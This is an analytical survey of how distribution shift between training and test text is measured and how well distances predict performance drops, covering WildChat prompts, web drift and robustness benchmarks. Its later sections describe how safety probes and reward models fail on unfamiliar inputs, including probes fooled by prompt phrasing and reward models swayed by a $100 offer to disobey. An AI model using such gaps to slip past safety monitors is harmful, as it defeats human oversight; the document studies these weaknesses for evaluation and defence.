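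The results for the divergence follow partly from its symmetry. Jensen-Shannon divergence is the same in both directions, whereas the difference in difficulty changes sign when source and target swap places. In the example, it is 15 points from film reviews to tweets and −15 points from tweets to film reviews. When a study includes both directions for every pair, these differences cancel, and their correlation with any symmetric distance is exactly zero. A symmetric distance can therefore predict the source drop only as far as it predicts the target drop, and differences in difficulty act as noise. For linear correlations,

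correlation with source drop = correlation with target drop × (spread of target drops / spread of source drops)

where spread means standard deviation. For writing titles, the spreads were 1.47 and 2.70, so a correlation of 0.38 with the target drop should shrink to about 0.21 with the source drop. Calderon and colleagues found 0.09. For opinions on particular features, the spreads were almost equal, and the formula gives 0.50 against an actual 0.53. The match is only approximate because these are rank correlations averaged over several models. A better symmetric measure might predict target drops better, but it would face the same limit on source drops.

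Calderon and colleagues recommend reporting both drops, and prefer the target drop if only one is available. Measuring the target drop requires enough labelled target text to train a second model, so it is more useful in research, where the labels already exist. *OT on the Map* (2026), which studies shifts between geographic regions, also uses a target-trained model as its reference. It reports that embedding-based distances predicted lost performance much better than purely geographic distances did.

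The study also tested large language models prompted with four worked examples from the source. For these models, the divergence correlated with the source drop at −0.04 to 0.20 and with the target drop at −0.08 to 0.26. Each correlation was based on only three different distances, because this part of the study used three datasets per task. The average drops were mostly smaller than for fine-tuned models, probably because a few examples in a prompt do not change the model's weights.

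### Vocabulary, structure and meaning

A single distance combines changes that may affect a model in different ways. In *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift*, Chang, Halder and colleagues (2023) separate the differences between a text and the training data into three kinds of drift.

Vocabulary drift is a change in content words, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives. It is high between "The dog was happy" and "The beagle was ecstatic", although they mean much the same. For a text with n content words, the measure is the cross-entropy

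vocabulary drift = −(1/n) · Σ log P(w)

where P(w) is the share of word w among the content words of the training data.

Structural drift is a change in grammar. To measure it, Chang and colleagues replaced every word with its part of speech and tested how well a simple model of the training data predicted each part of speech from the previous four. "Yesterday, I was surprised by a dog" has little structural drift from "Usually, she is recognized by the audience", although the two share few words.

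Semantic drift is a change in meaning that the other two measures miss, as when "sick" comes to mean "very cool". Chang and colleagues measured it by comparing each content word's embeddings in the new text with its embeddings in the training data, then averaging the results. This measure captures only changes in the meaning of individual words. The three kinds of drift overlapped somewhat, with correlations between 0.10 and 0.50.

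Chang and colleagues used the drift scores to predict whether a model would classify each text correctly. They fitted this predictor only on labelled source texts, so it needed no target labels. They then averaged its predicted probabilities over a target dataset to estimate the model's accuracy there. They tested it on Amazon reviews, divided either by product category or by year, and on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs from several genres in which a model must judge whether one sentence follows from the other.

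In the table, error is the predictor's error as a percentage of the error from assuming that accuracy will not change, so a value above 100 is worse than assuming no change. Ranking is the predictor's AUC for separating correctly classified target texts from misclassified ones, where guessing gives 0.5.

| Predictor | Error: categories, years, MNLI | Ranking: categories, years, MNLI |
|---|---|---|
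| Jensen-Shannon | 98, 106, 119 | 0.52, 0.53, 0.50 |
| Vocabulary drift alone | 52, 106, 82 | 0.57, 0.57, 0.50 |
| All three kinds of drift | 52, 85, 81 | 0.60, 0.60, 0.53 |
| Embeddings from the fine-tuned model | 82, 237, 142 | 0.82, 0.83, 0.68 |

Using all three kinds of drift reduced the prediction error by an average of 16.8% compared with the best earlier measure, though for product categories vocabulary drift did as well on its own. The accuracy changes were also small, averaging about 1 point for categories, 0.2 for years and 1.8 for MNLI. Judging by these averages and their spread, the typical error for categories fell from about 1.5 points to 0.8.

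The three kinds of drift were poor at picking out individual texts that the model would get wrong. Distances between embeddings from the fine-tuned model were much better at this but predicted overall accuracy poorly. In one test, a model trained on telephone conversations scored 84.1% on fiction. The prediction from the three kinds of drift was off by 0.9 points, and the one from the fine-tuned embeddings by 7.2. A developer could therefore use the embeddings to choose which texts a person should check, and the three kinds of drift to estimate accuracy on the whole dataset.

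### Three datasets at a time

Jensen-Shannon divergence did well in Kashyap and colleagues' work but came last of the four measures that Pokharel and Agrawal compared in *Estimating Semantic Similarity between In-Domain and Out-of-Domain Samples* (2023). They fine-tuned BERT on each of 12 datasets, three for each of four tasks, and tested each model on all three datasets for its task. Wasserstein distance was the most consistent measure by one rank correlation, tracking performance in 10 of the 12 cases.

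The two studies used different versions of Jensen-Shannon. Kashyap and colleagues applied the formula to word frequencies in whole datasets, while Pokharel and Agrawal applied it to word embeddings from only 20 randomly chosen texts per dataset.

Each correlation had only three points, one of which was the source dataset itself. Most models scored best on their own source, so a measure could get a rank correlation in the right direction just by placing the source's test texts closest to its training texts, even if it put the other two datasets in the wrong order. The 10 successes are therefore weak evidence that Wasserstein distance can predict which of two new datasets a model will do worse on.

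Mismatched labels also seem to explain some of the accuracies. Pokharel and Agrawal's model trained on IMDb film reviews classified only 17% of SST-2's film-review sentences correctly, although guessing would have got about half right. Reversing all its answers would have given 83%, almost the same as the 82.6% that Qiu and colleagues found for BERT on the same two datasets. Models trained on SST-2 similarly scored 21% on IMDb and 16% on Yelp. Most likely, SST-2's positive and negative labels were reversed relative to those of the other two datasets. If so, some of the largest drops in accuracy come from a labelling difference that no measure of the texts could detect.

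### When the labels do not match

Differences in labels can also be deliberate. In entity recognition, one dataset may label only people, places and organisations, while another also labels products or organs of the body. *How different is different?* (2025) compares 12 such datasets, including news, tweets, emails, medical notes and financial reports. For each pair, the researchers used chi-square to measure the distance between word frequencies and between label counts, and maximum mean discrepancy to measure the distance between sentence embeddings. They fine-tuned BERT on each dataset and tested it on all the others.

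All three distances correlated significantly with lost performance. The distance based on label counts had the clearest relationship (p < 0.0001), followed by those based on sentence embeddings (p = 0.002) and word frequencies (p = 0.042). The study therefore supports using text distances when no target labels are available, although it found that differences in labels mattered more.

The Broad Twitter Corpus and WNUT-17, both collections of social media text, were the closest pair of all by word frequencies, but a model trained on the first did much worse on the second. The Broad Twitter Corpus has three entity types and WNUT-17 has six, and a model cannot use a label such as "product" if it has never seen it, however familiar the text is. Some specialised datasets had no labels in common with others, which produced scores of zero that could have been predicted by comparing the lists of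 labels.

Shared labels do not guarantee a small drop either. A model trained on OntoNotes, a broad collection of news, conversation and web text, lost 63 F1 points on a dataset of emails that shared labels with OntoNotes. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed entities and false alarms.

### Detectors of machine-written text

A greater distance can even accompany a smaller drop in performance. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) trained five detectors to tell ChatGPT's answers from human ones, then tested them on answers from five other language models. They measured how far each model's answers were from ChatGPT's in the embeddings of DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, and correlated these distances with each detector's loss of AUC.

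Across three distance measures and two sets of questions, all six correlations were negative, from −0.30 to −0.44. Answers from a small Qwen model were among the closest to ChatGPT's, with a Wasserstein distance of 0.68, but they reduced one detector's AUC by 0.085. Answers from a Llama model were farther away, at 0.82, and reduced that detector's AUC by only 0.009.

Baidya and colleagues suggest that answers close to a detector's training examples confuse it, but it is unclear why that resemblance should make them harder to recognise. The distance may have been measured from the wrong texts. A detector has to separate machine text from human text, and distance from ChatGPT does not show how close a text is to human writing. A model's answers could be far from ChatGPT's and even farther from people's, which would make them easy to detect.

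The negative result is also less certain than six correlations would normally make it. The Fréchet score was the square of the Wasserstein distance, so the two measures had to rank the models identically. Each correlation used 25 combinations of detector and model but only five different distances, one for each model. Only one of the six correlations was statistically significant, and the test treated all 25 combinations as independent.

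### Many combinations from few datasets

The same problem affects most of these studies. Kashyap and colleagues formed their 20 sentiment combinations from four kinds of product review and one collection of film reviews. The film reviews are the source or the target in eight of them. Suppose models lose much more accuracy between film and product reviews than between two kinds of product review. Any measure that puts the film reviews far from the rest could then show a strong correlation, even if it ranked the other 12 combinations at random. Replacing the film reviews with, say, toy reviews might make the correlation disappear.

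An ordinary significance test treats the 20 combinations as independent. A fairer test shuffles the datasets' names in the table of distances and checks how often the correlation is at least as high as the real one. With five datasets there are 120 possible arrangements, so a strong result can still be convincing, but with three there are only six, so even a perfect correlation would occur by chance at least one time in six.

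High correlations from few datasets are therefore hard to interpret. *TabMF* (2026), which studies tabular data rather than text, reports a rank correlation of 0.93 between distance and accuracy drop. The correlation uses one distance and one average drop for each of nine tasks, and the paper does not claim on this evidence that one encoder is better than another.

### Different tasks and small drops

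Different tasks also depend on different features of a text. Kashyap and colleagues cite earlier work that attributed most tagging errors to words missing from the training data. They found that tagging performance fell less when the datasets shared more vocabulary (a correlation of −0.437). In question answering, the model receives a passage that contains the answer, so unfamiliar words may matter less. This could be why Calderon and colleagues found an average drop of only 0.6 points in that task, and why word frequencies did not predict it.

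Small drops are also hard to predict because chance errors can easily change their order. Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, studied this with offensive tweets from 15 American cities and Amazon reviews from 15 product categories. They trained or prompted a second model to predict which texts the first would get wrong, then ranked the cities or categories by the predicted number of errors.

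For the cities, the best language model's ranking had an average correlation of 0.64 with the true ranking. For the product categories, the same model's correlation was −0.02, and the highest for any model was only 0.39. Accuracy varied more across the cities (a standard deviation of 2.8 points) than across the product categories (1.5 points). Even if all 3,000 reviews in each category were used for testing, chance alone would make the measured accuracy vary by about 0.8 points, more than half of the 1.5-point spread. When Rammouz and colleagues artificially widened the gaps in accuracy, the correlations rose from about 0.2 to 0.8.

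This may also explain some of the difference between tasks in Calderon and colleagues' results, where the divergence correlated best with performance drops on the two tasks with the largest average drops. They found that larger fine-tuned models tended to lose less performance when the domain changed. Better models could therefore make a distance measure look worse by leaving less variation in the drops to predict.

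Methods that predict errors directly also take the model into account. *RADAR* (Cadet, Nowak and Chin, 2026) predicts the benefit of extra training data instead of a drop in performance. It compares how texts' representations change from layer to layer inside a model, within one domain and across two, and uses the result to rank extra datasets by how much each would improve accuracy on a target. Across ten settings covering text and images, its measure ranked first in six but outside the top three in three others.

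### Text seen in pretraining

Models such as BERT learn from general text before fine-tuning, so a target corpus can be far from the fine-tuning data but similar to the pretraining text. A distance measured only from the fine-tuning data will then overstate how new the target is to the model.

Distance from the pretraining data did not reliably predict performance in a study by Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023), *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*. They compared two large pretraining datasets with the tasks in BIG-bench Lite, a varied collection of tests for language models. They tried six measures, including Kullback-Leibler divergence, MAUVE and perplexity, on models with up to seven billion parameters. None of the 30 correlations with performance was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The measures did not correlate significantly with one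 another either, so two of them could disagree about which task was closer to the pretraining data.

Similarity to the pretraining data did matter when the task stayed the same. Yauney and colleagues tested whether a model trained mostly on English could tell which of two internet forums a post came from. Accuracy tended to fall as they translated more of each post into another language. But when the task was to tell whether posts from the same forums dated from before or after noon, accuracy was no better than chance even in English, although the texts were about as close to the pretraining data as before. Comparing scores across different tasks therefore mixes the effect of similarity with large differences in difficulty, as the source drop does on a smaller scale.

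Yauney and colleagues do not claim to have disproved that similarity helps. All the tasks may have been so close to the pretraining data that the remaining differences were too small to matter. *LMD3* (2024) disputes their more general conclusion, arguing that similarity can explain a significant part of the variation in performance with the right measure and kind of analysis.

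## Shifts measured in real use and over time

In benchmark studies, researchers choose which datasets to pair, and the differences between those datasets may not resemble the differences among texts a working system receives. Records of real use contain shifts that actually happened, in their natural proportions. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave people free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to keep their conversations. The resulting dataset holds a million conversations, each labelled with its time and region of origin.

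### Prompts split by time, user and place

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum divided 479,000 English conversations from WildChat by time, user group and place. They split the conversations, which ran from April 2023 to May 2024, into 12 consecutive groups of equal size, which they call months. They sorted users into eight groups by when each user first appeared and how many prompts they sent per day. The nine places they picked include California, Paris and Tokyo. Pairing these parts gave 192 settings, each with one set of prompts for training and another for testing.

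They produced 81 models by fine-tuning three models on each of 27 sets of training prompts and the original chatbot's answers. In each setting, they compared a model trained on other prompts (the shifted model) with a comparison model whose training data included prompts from the same month, user group or place as the test. Both models answered the same 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better.

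Besides MAUVE, BLEU and perplexity, Seegmiller and Preum used the Δ-score, the probability that a random test prompt is more typical of the training prompts than a random training prompt is. A score of 0.5 means no shift. The table gives averages over the three models. A larger shift should lower the Δ-score, MAUVE and BLEU, and raise perplexity. Perplexity cannot be below 1, so the paper's perplexity figures must already be rescaled.

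| Split | MAUVE | Δ-score | BLEU | Perplexity | Shifted model lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.0086 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| User group | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.0075 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Time | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.0100 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Place | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.0186 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

User-group shifts were the smallest by all four measures, yet the shifted model lost about twice as often across user groups as across time. Shifts between places were far larger by these measures, but the loss rate was almost the same as for user groups. By perplexity, different user groups were closer together than random samples. Seegmiller and Preum suggest that pretraining on vast amounts of text makes perplexity less sensitive to the shift. Repetitive prompts from heavy users could also lower perplexity, because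 they are easy to predict.

Within the time split, as the gap between training and test months grew, MAUVE fell (indicating greater distance) and the shifted model tended to lose more often. When one model trained on months 0 to 3 was tested on prompts from month 7, it lost 53% of comparisons and won 30%.

### Why the loss rates are not comparable

With 16% of comparisons tied, two equally good models would each lose 42% of the time. The observed loss rate was 44%, so the damage from the passage of time was small on average. The paper's headline figure, an average loss rate of 73% over all settings, should likewise be compared with a little over 40% rather than with zero.

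The comparison model's advantage over the shifted model also depended on the type of shift. For user groups and places, the comparison model trained only on prompts from the test group or place, while the shifted model trained on none of them. For time, the comparison model trained on every month up to and including the test month. In the example above, half of its data came from months 0 to 3, the same months as the shifted model's data, and only about an eighth came from month 7. Models trained on such similar data should perform similarly even if the prompts have changed a lot.

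This overlap probably explains much of the mismatch between distance and loss of performance. Tokyo and California had a MAUVE of 0.54, the same as the average for shifts over time, but the model trained on Tokyo prompts lost 77% of comparisons on Californian ones. The overlap also shrinks as the time gap grows, which gives the comparison model a larger advantage. Part of the rise in losses over time could therefore come from the experimental design.

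Seegmiller and Preum measured the distance between 72 random pairs of prompt sets but reported no loss rates for such pairs. Two models trained on random samples should win equally often. If one lost 80% of the time, the cause would have to be something other than the shift. Comparing models trained on random samples would be especially useful for the user groups, where a win rate of 2% is surprisingly low for two models that started out identical and were trained on the same number of answers from the same chatbot.

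The judge's verdicts also don't show how much better one answer is than the other. A slightly worse answer and a useless one both count as losses, so a model could lose 87% of comparisons and still be nearly as helpful. Seegmiller and Preum acknowledge that language models have known limitations as judges.

### A few heavy users can look like a region

Seegmiller and Preum kept only conversations that WildChat labels as English, but one of their examples from Paris is in French. Mislabelled prompts like this would make Paris look farther from the other places than its English prompts alone would. The paper doesn't report how many there are, so their effect on the average MAUVE of 0.05 is unknown.

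Language cannot be the whole explanation, because four of the nine places are American states other than California. In the paper's examples, both prompts from Pennsylvania ask for a script about college sports, and both from Massachusetts ask for a vividly detailed story. Another reason could therefore be the habits of a few enthusiasts in each state, rather than of its users in general.

WildChat has some very heavy users. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) found that 2% of the users who asked for fiction accounted for more than 80% of the fiction conversations. Keeping only one conversation per user reduced fiction's share of the sample from 34% to 7.1%. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found a single prompt template in 81,196 conversations.

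Seegmiller and Preum removed exact repeats, but a template with one word changed still counted as a new prompt. They also split each group's data by prompt rather than by user, so near-copies from one person could appear in both the comparison model's training data and the test data. This would help the comparison model most in the splits by user group and place, where the shifted model had trained on no prompts from the tested group or place. One template from high-volume users appears several times in their examples.

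Keeping one prompt per person would show how much of the shift comes from a few people. But it would remove the natural proportions that make these records valuable, since a real service has to answer its heavy users as often as they write. WildChat's proportions are also not those of all chatbot users, because its users chose to give their data in exchange for free access. Later data may not reflect people's habits. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports that the number of conversations in a newer version of WildChat jumped after September 2024, as did templated messages that resemble automated use.

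### A test set that no longer matches its users

Companies often cannot read what their users type. Levit, Ledgard and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications*, describe how Microsoft measures drift without doing so. A language model labels each request by 17 properties, such as purpose and formality. A program adds four that need no language model, such as length, and only these 21 labels leave the protected system. For each property, Levit and colleagues take the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence between live traffic and a test set. They then convert this distance d into an alignment score:

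alignment = max(0, 1 − d / average d after shuffling)

Shuffling randomly reassigns the test set's shares among the possible labels. A score of 1 means the shares are identical, and 0 means the test set is no closer to real traffic than a shuffled version would be. The shuffled baseline is therefore a reference point for no relationship, whereas self-distance is one for no shift. The overall score is a weighted average of the scores for each property.

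For requests to create Excel files, Microsoft's old hand-made test set had an alignment of only 0.284 with a week of traffic from April 2026. Levit and colleagues generated a new set with a mix of labels similar to that of live traffic, and this set scored 0.917. On a scale from 1 to 5, a language model rated the accuracy of the system's output at 4.29 on the old set and 3.71 on the new one, so testing on the old set had apparently overstated the system's accuracy.

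However, a language model wrote the new requests, and they may be harder than real ones with the same labels. The score also measures each property separately, so a simpler generator that ignored how properties go together still scored 0.897, even though it often produces implausible requests, such as a legal document in a casual tone. The old set was never a sample of real traffic, so its low score does not show how much users had changed.

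### When the documents change

Both the documents a search engine covers and the queries it receives change over time. In *LongEval at CLEF 2025*, Cancellieri, El-Ebshihy and colleagues (2025) tested search systems on monthly snapshots from Qwant, a French search engine. Snapshots further apart in time had a smaller share of documents in common. The table shows how well three systems ordered their top ten results in 2023, on a scale from 0 to 1.

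| System | March | May | August | Change, March to August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes results that earlier users clicked | 0.529 | 0.498 | 0.374 | −29% |
| Entry from a team called RISE | 0.487 | 0.484 | 0.381 | −22% |
| BM25, a standard word-matching formula | 0.282 | 0.293 | 0.254 | −10% |

Many systems' scores changed little between March and May, then fell sharply by August. BM25 does not learn from past clicks, so its decline suggests that the August searches were harder. The score of the system that relied on earlier clicks fell much more, probably because fewer of those clicks still applied. Document overlap is the same for each system, so it could not have predicted that their scores would fall by different amounts.

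A large change in documents can also do little harm. In *Still Fresh?*, Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026) studied questions about LangChain, a toolkit for building software with language models. LangChain's own code and documentation shrank by 67% between October 2024 and October 2025. Yet the newer material still fully supported the answers to all but one of 203 questions, because related projects covered the same information. The best search models lost only about two points on a 100-point scale. The systems searched ten projects together, and that combined collection shrank by only 10%, so the apparent size of the change depended on which documents one counted.

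In *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) found much larger losses when they measured distance for individual passages. They took Wikipedia passages that people had edited over the years and compared each with the version in a model's training data. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one model's accuracy fell from 71.1% on the most similar passages to 12.5% on the least similar. People's accuracy did not consistently decline, so the edits had not simply made the questions unanswerable.

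The 12.5% score is far below what guessing would achieve on yes-or-no questions. Wu and colleagues had removed every question that the model could answer correctly without the passage, so a model that ignored the passage would get almost all the remaining questions wrong. The low score may therefore mean that when a passage looked unfamiliar, the model repeated the answers it had given without the passage.

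### Years of drift as a yardstick

An embedding distance is easier to interpret when compared with a familiar one from the same encoder. To provide such reference distances for web text, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, divided three training corpora, FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC, by year and measured how far each year's average embedding was from the 2013 average. The distance grew almost every year.

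Drift within one corpus since 2013 reached roughly the distance between the 2013 portions of DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC, and about half the distance between the 2013 portions of FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline. Mansour and Heckel's classifier distinguished FineWeb-Edu from DCLM-Baseline with 98.5% accuracy. Someone measuring how far new prompts are from a model's training data could use the same encoder to express that distance as a fraction of the gap between two such corpora, or as years of web drift.

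Anyone who uses this yardstick has to name the pair of corpora, since one of these gaps is about twice the other. The ratio also doesn't indicate direction, so text that has shifted by half the distance between FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline may not have become more like DCLM-Baseline. Averages can hide changes in spread, but Thomas and colleagues found that how tightly the texts cluster had changed little compared with the averages.

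Some of the drift comes from how Common Crawl collects pages. In 2017, it began to include many more websites, and the mix of subjects changed more sharply that year than in any other. Text written by language models probably contributed after 2022, although the drift had started long before.

Thomas and colleagues also measured what this drift costs a model. They trained a small language model on each year's text and tested it on every year. For training year s and test year t, they calculated

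excess loss = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

where L is the model's average prediction error. Like the target drop in benchmark studies, this removes the effect of harder years. Excess loss rose smoothly with the number of years between training and testing. It rose faster when models trained on older text had to predict newer text than in the opposite direction. A symmetric distance, such as the one between two years' averages, cannot capture this difference.

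Test results also become less informative with age. Thomas and colleagues tested 19 models on 12 collections of dated tasks and tried to predict each model's score for the following year. Predictions based only on the latest year's score were off by an average of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for predictions based on the average of all earlier years. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did better on questions about more recent news articles but worse at matching citations in more recent scientific papers, so scores did not always get worse over time.

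## What follows for claims that robustness carries across domains

Researchers usually test whether a model is robust by training it on one dataset and reporting how much accuracy it keeps on a few others with different names, which they call out-of-distribution. Their claims seldom rest on records of real use or on measured distances between the datasets. Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), in the survey *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, define robustness as performance on any distribution other than the training distribution, however near or far. They add that what counts as different usually depends on how people understand the data.

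Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) built an early benchmark of this kind in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*. They paired similar datasets, such as SST-2's short film reviews by experts and IMDb's long ones by ordinary viewers. They also split single datasets by metadata, for example into reviews of women's and men's clothing. A BERT model trained on sentence pairs from telephone conversations scored 81.4% on other telephone conversations, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that pretrained models can generalise across various shifts.

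"Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness" can compare models without measuring the distance between corpora, because every model faced the same shifts. On one task, an older model lost more than 35% of its performance while RoBERTa improved slightly. But the broader conclusion about robustness across domains depends on how different letters are from telephone calls, which the paper did not measure. Yuan and colleagues later compared the average embeddings of 21 pairs of sentiment datasets, and the film-review collections SST and IMDb were the third most similar pair.

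*On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) states as an assumption that two datasets are out-of-distribution for the models it tests. Yuan and colleagues argue that the only confirmed shift for large language models is one of time, so a test needs data released after the model's training data was collected. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) uses Reddit-style prompts to train a method for steering a model's answers, then tests it on two other prompt collections. It calls one of them "substantially out of distribution" because the prompts are malicious. The method beat its rivals on both collections, and the paper takes this as a sign of robustness, but a method can beat its rivals on new prompts and still do much worse than it did on the kind it was trained on.

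The name of a shift can depend on the study's design. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) calls one set of mathematical problems a "domain shift" for models trained on general chat and a "token-level shift" for models trained on mathematics. The label can reasonably change with the training data, since a distance always involves two corpora, but the researchers assigned the categories by subject. *aiXamine* (2025), a testing platform, goes further and combines results from several scenarios into one robustness score. Some of its test sentences come from SST-2, with changes of style such as "doth" for "do".

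### Choosing shifts by the damage they do

Yuan and colleagues objected that researchers were choosing datasets by popularity. They used a stricter procedure to build a benchmark called BOSS, which covers five tasks, each with one source dataset and three target datasets. They looked for targets with low embedding similarity to the source, then gave priority to those on which a model trained on the source lost the most accuracy. The table shows their candidates for sentiment analysis. The source was Amazon reviews, on which the model scored 90.9%.

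| Candidate | Similarity to Amazon | Accuracy | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSC, product reviews | 86 | 95.6% | no |
| DynaSent, deliberately difficult sentences | 57 | 47.4% | yes |
| Yelp reviews | 49 | 89.3% | no |
| IMDb film reviews | 37 | 92.7% | no |
| SST film reviews | 34 | 75.2% | yes |
| SemEval tweets | 25 | 49.9% | yes |

DynaSent was the second most similar to Amazon, yet the model did worst on it. Its makers looked for sentences that models find hard, and the similarity score does not capture that difficulty. Across all six candidates, the rank correlation between similarity and accuracy is only 0.37. Without DynaSent it is 0.90, though five datasets are too few to support a firm conclusion. IMDb and DSC also contain no neutral reviews, which probably made them easier.

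The three chosen datasets are those with the lowest accuracy. Choosing shifts this way makes any conclusion about the size of the drop circular. The model averages 57% on the chosen three and 75% on all six. On the other three it averages 93%, which is higher than its score on Amazon itself, so it would have looked perfectly robust if those had been chosen instead.

Yuan and colleagues had a good reason to choose hard targets, because a benchmark for comparing training methods needs room for improvement. Their benchmark can show which of two methods does better on hard targets, but not how much accuracy a model typically loses on new text. It is also not a fair test of distance measures, because they chose the targets partly by how much accuracy dropped on them. Since they picked targets that were hard for one particular model, a second model may look more robust simply because the targets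 weren't chosen to be hard for it.

### From five domains to a sixth

Suppose a model keeps its accuracy on five new domains, and its developers infer that it will also do so on a sixth. In an example with invented numbers, a classifier trained on film reviews scores 90% on them. Other domains differ from film reviews in vocabulary and in how much irony they contain, and the unit of distance is the self-distance of film reviews. The classifier's accuracy stays the same when the vocabulary changes, but falls by eight percentage points for each unit of distance in irony.

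| Test domain | Change in vocabulary | Change in irony | Distance from film reviews | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 1 | 0 | 1 | 90% |
| Game reviews | 2 | 0 | 2 | 90% |
| Restaurant reviews | 3 | 0 | 3 | 90% |
| Phone reviews | 4 | 0 | 4 | 90% |
| Tool reviews | 5 | 0 | 5 | 90% |
| Film forum posts | 0 | 3 | 3 | 66% |

If the developers report only the first five accuracies, a reader cannot tell whether those five domains were far from the film reviews or all within one unit, no farther than another sample of film reviews. Reporting the distances would show which, but it would also make it look safer than it is to infer that the classifier will work on a new domain. The classifier stayed accurate at a distance of 5, but its accuracy falls by 24 points on the forum posts, which are only 3 away, because they differ in another direction.

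The distances between the forum posts and the five tested domains would have given a warning. The nearest domain, book reviews, is at a distance of 3.2, so none of the five resembles the forum posts. But the warning appears only if the measure responds to irony. An encoder that ignored irony would put the forum posts at distance zero from film reviews.

Real embeddings have far more than two dimensions. In a 768-dimensional embedding, the averages of five test domains can differ from the source's average in at most five independent directions, so at least 763 are untested. Most of those directions may not affect the model, but the five results do not show which ones do.

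The small number of domains also limits what the results can show. Even if the developers had drawn their five domains at random from all those the model would meet, five successes would rule out only failure rates above 45%, at 95% confidence. Getting that bound below 10% would take 29 domains without a failure, and testing more texts within the same five would not lower it.

Robustness in one domain is better evidence of robustness in another when the two are closely related. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested 19 safety classifiers on eight domains. Each classifier did better in some domains than in others, but the pattern was consistent across the subdomains of any one domain. Li and colleagues' survey cites training methods that improve performance under one kind of shift but worsen it under another.

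### Safety methods on hand-picked shifts

Good results on a few convenient datasets are especially weak evidence that a safety method will work in other domains, because people who want to misuse a model can search for the kinds of text on which the method fails.

*Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) tested reward models, which score answers and help developers train other models, on 69 shifts between training and test data. In one of the shifts meant only to be extreme, a model trained to judge answers to Python problems still judged 84% of answers about American history correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Other shifts tested for a specific failure, and in one of them, reward models trained on ordinary instructions often preferred a wrong answer when the instruction offered the responder $100 for disobeying.

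Most distance measures would probably treat adding an offer of $100 to an instruction as a much smaller change than moving from Python to history, because the offer adds only a sentence. But good answers to Python and history questions share many features, such as being helpful and resembling ordinary internet text, so a reward model can succeed on both by relying on those features. The probing shifts were designed so that relying on such features would lead to the wrong answer. Larger models did better on the extreme shifts but, on average, not on the probing ones. Clymer and colleagues chose the 15 shifts in their final benchmark partly because models did badly on them, so the benchmark's average has the same limitation as BOSS's.

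Many recent safety methods use probes, small classifiers that work from a language model's internal activity. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes to recognise malicious prompts from 18 datasets. The AUC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but 0.912 when each dataset was held out of training in turn. Holding out a dataset lowered accuracy on it by 1 to 25 points. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. Eleven of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognising the dataset was often enough to get the label right.

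Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found larger losses with probes trained on one harmless and one malicious dataset. Accuracy was at least 98.8% on unseen prompts from those two datasets, between 79% and 95% on a new harmless dataset, and between 0% and 43% on two new malicious ones. The probes classified most unfamiliar prompts as harmless, so a test on new harmless prompts alone would have made them look fairly robust.

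These probes had apparently learned how malicious prompts are phrased. When Wang, Wei and colleagues replaced the harmful content but kept the structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread", the probes still classified most of the prompts as malicious. Paraphrasing the harmless versions brought accuracy back to between 83% and 100%.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, checked whether such failures might occur only because the targets are harder. They trained a probe to detect deception in role-playing scenarios and tested it on three other datasets, where its AUC was 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606. Probes trained on the targets themselves reached 0.869 to 0.950, so the model's internal activity contained the information needed, and the first probe had learned to use the wrong features. Training on the role-playing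 data with only 8 to 15 well-chosen directions of that activity recovered most of the loss on the two harder targets, but choosing the directions required target labels. Yoo and Skapars call the dataset with the lowest score the most out-of-distribution, but they report no distance in their main text to support this.

### Results by direction of shift

An average over several shifts can hide a total failure on one of them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The short prompts had fewer than 10,000 tokens, while the ordinary long prompts averaged more than 900,000. The table shows four of the probes. The overall error also includes other tests, and weights false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

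| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary long prompts | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Attention, using only the highest-scoring tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% | 21.9% |
| Attention, using the highest-scoring short passage | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |

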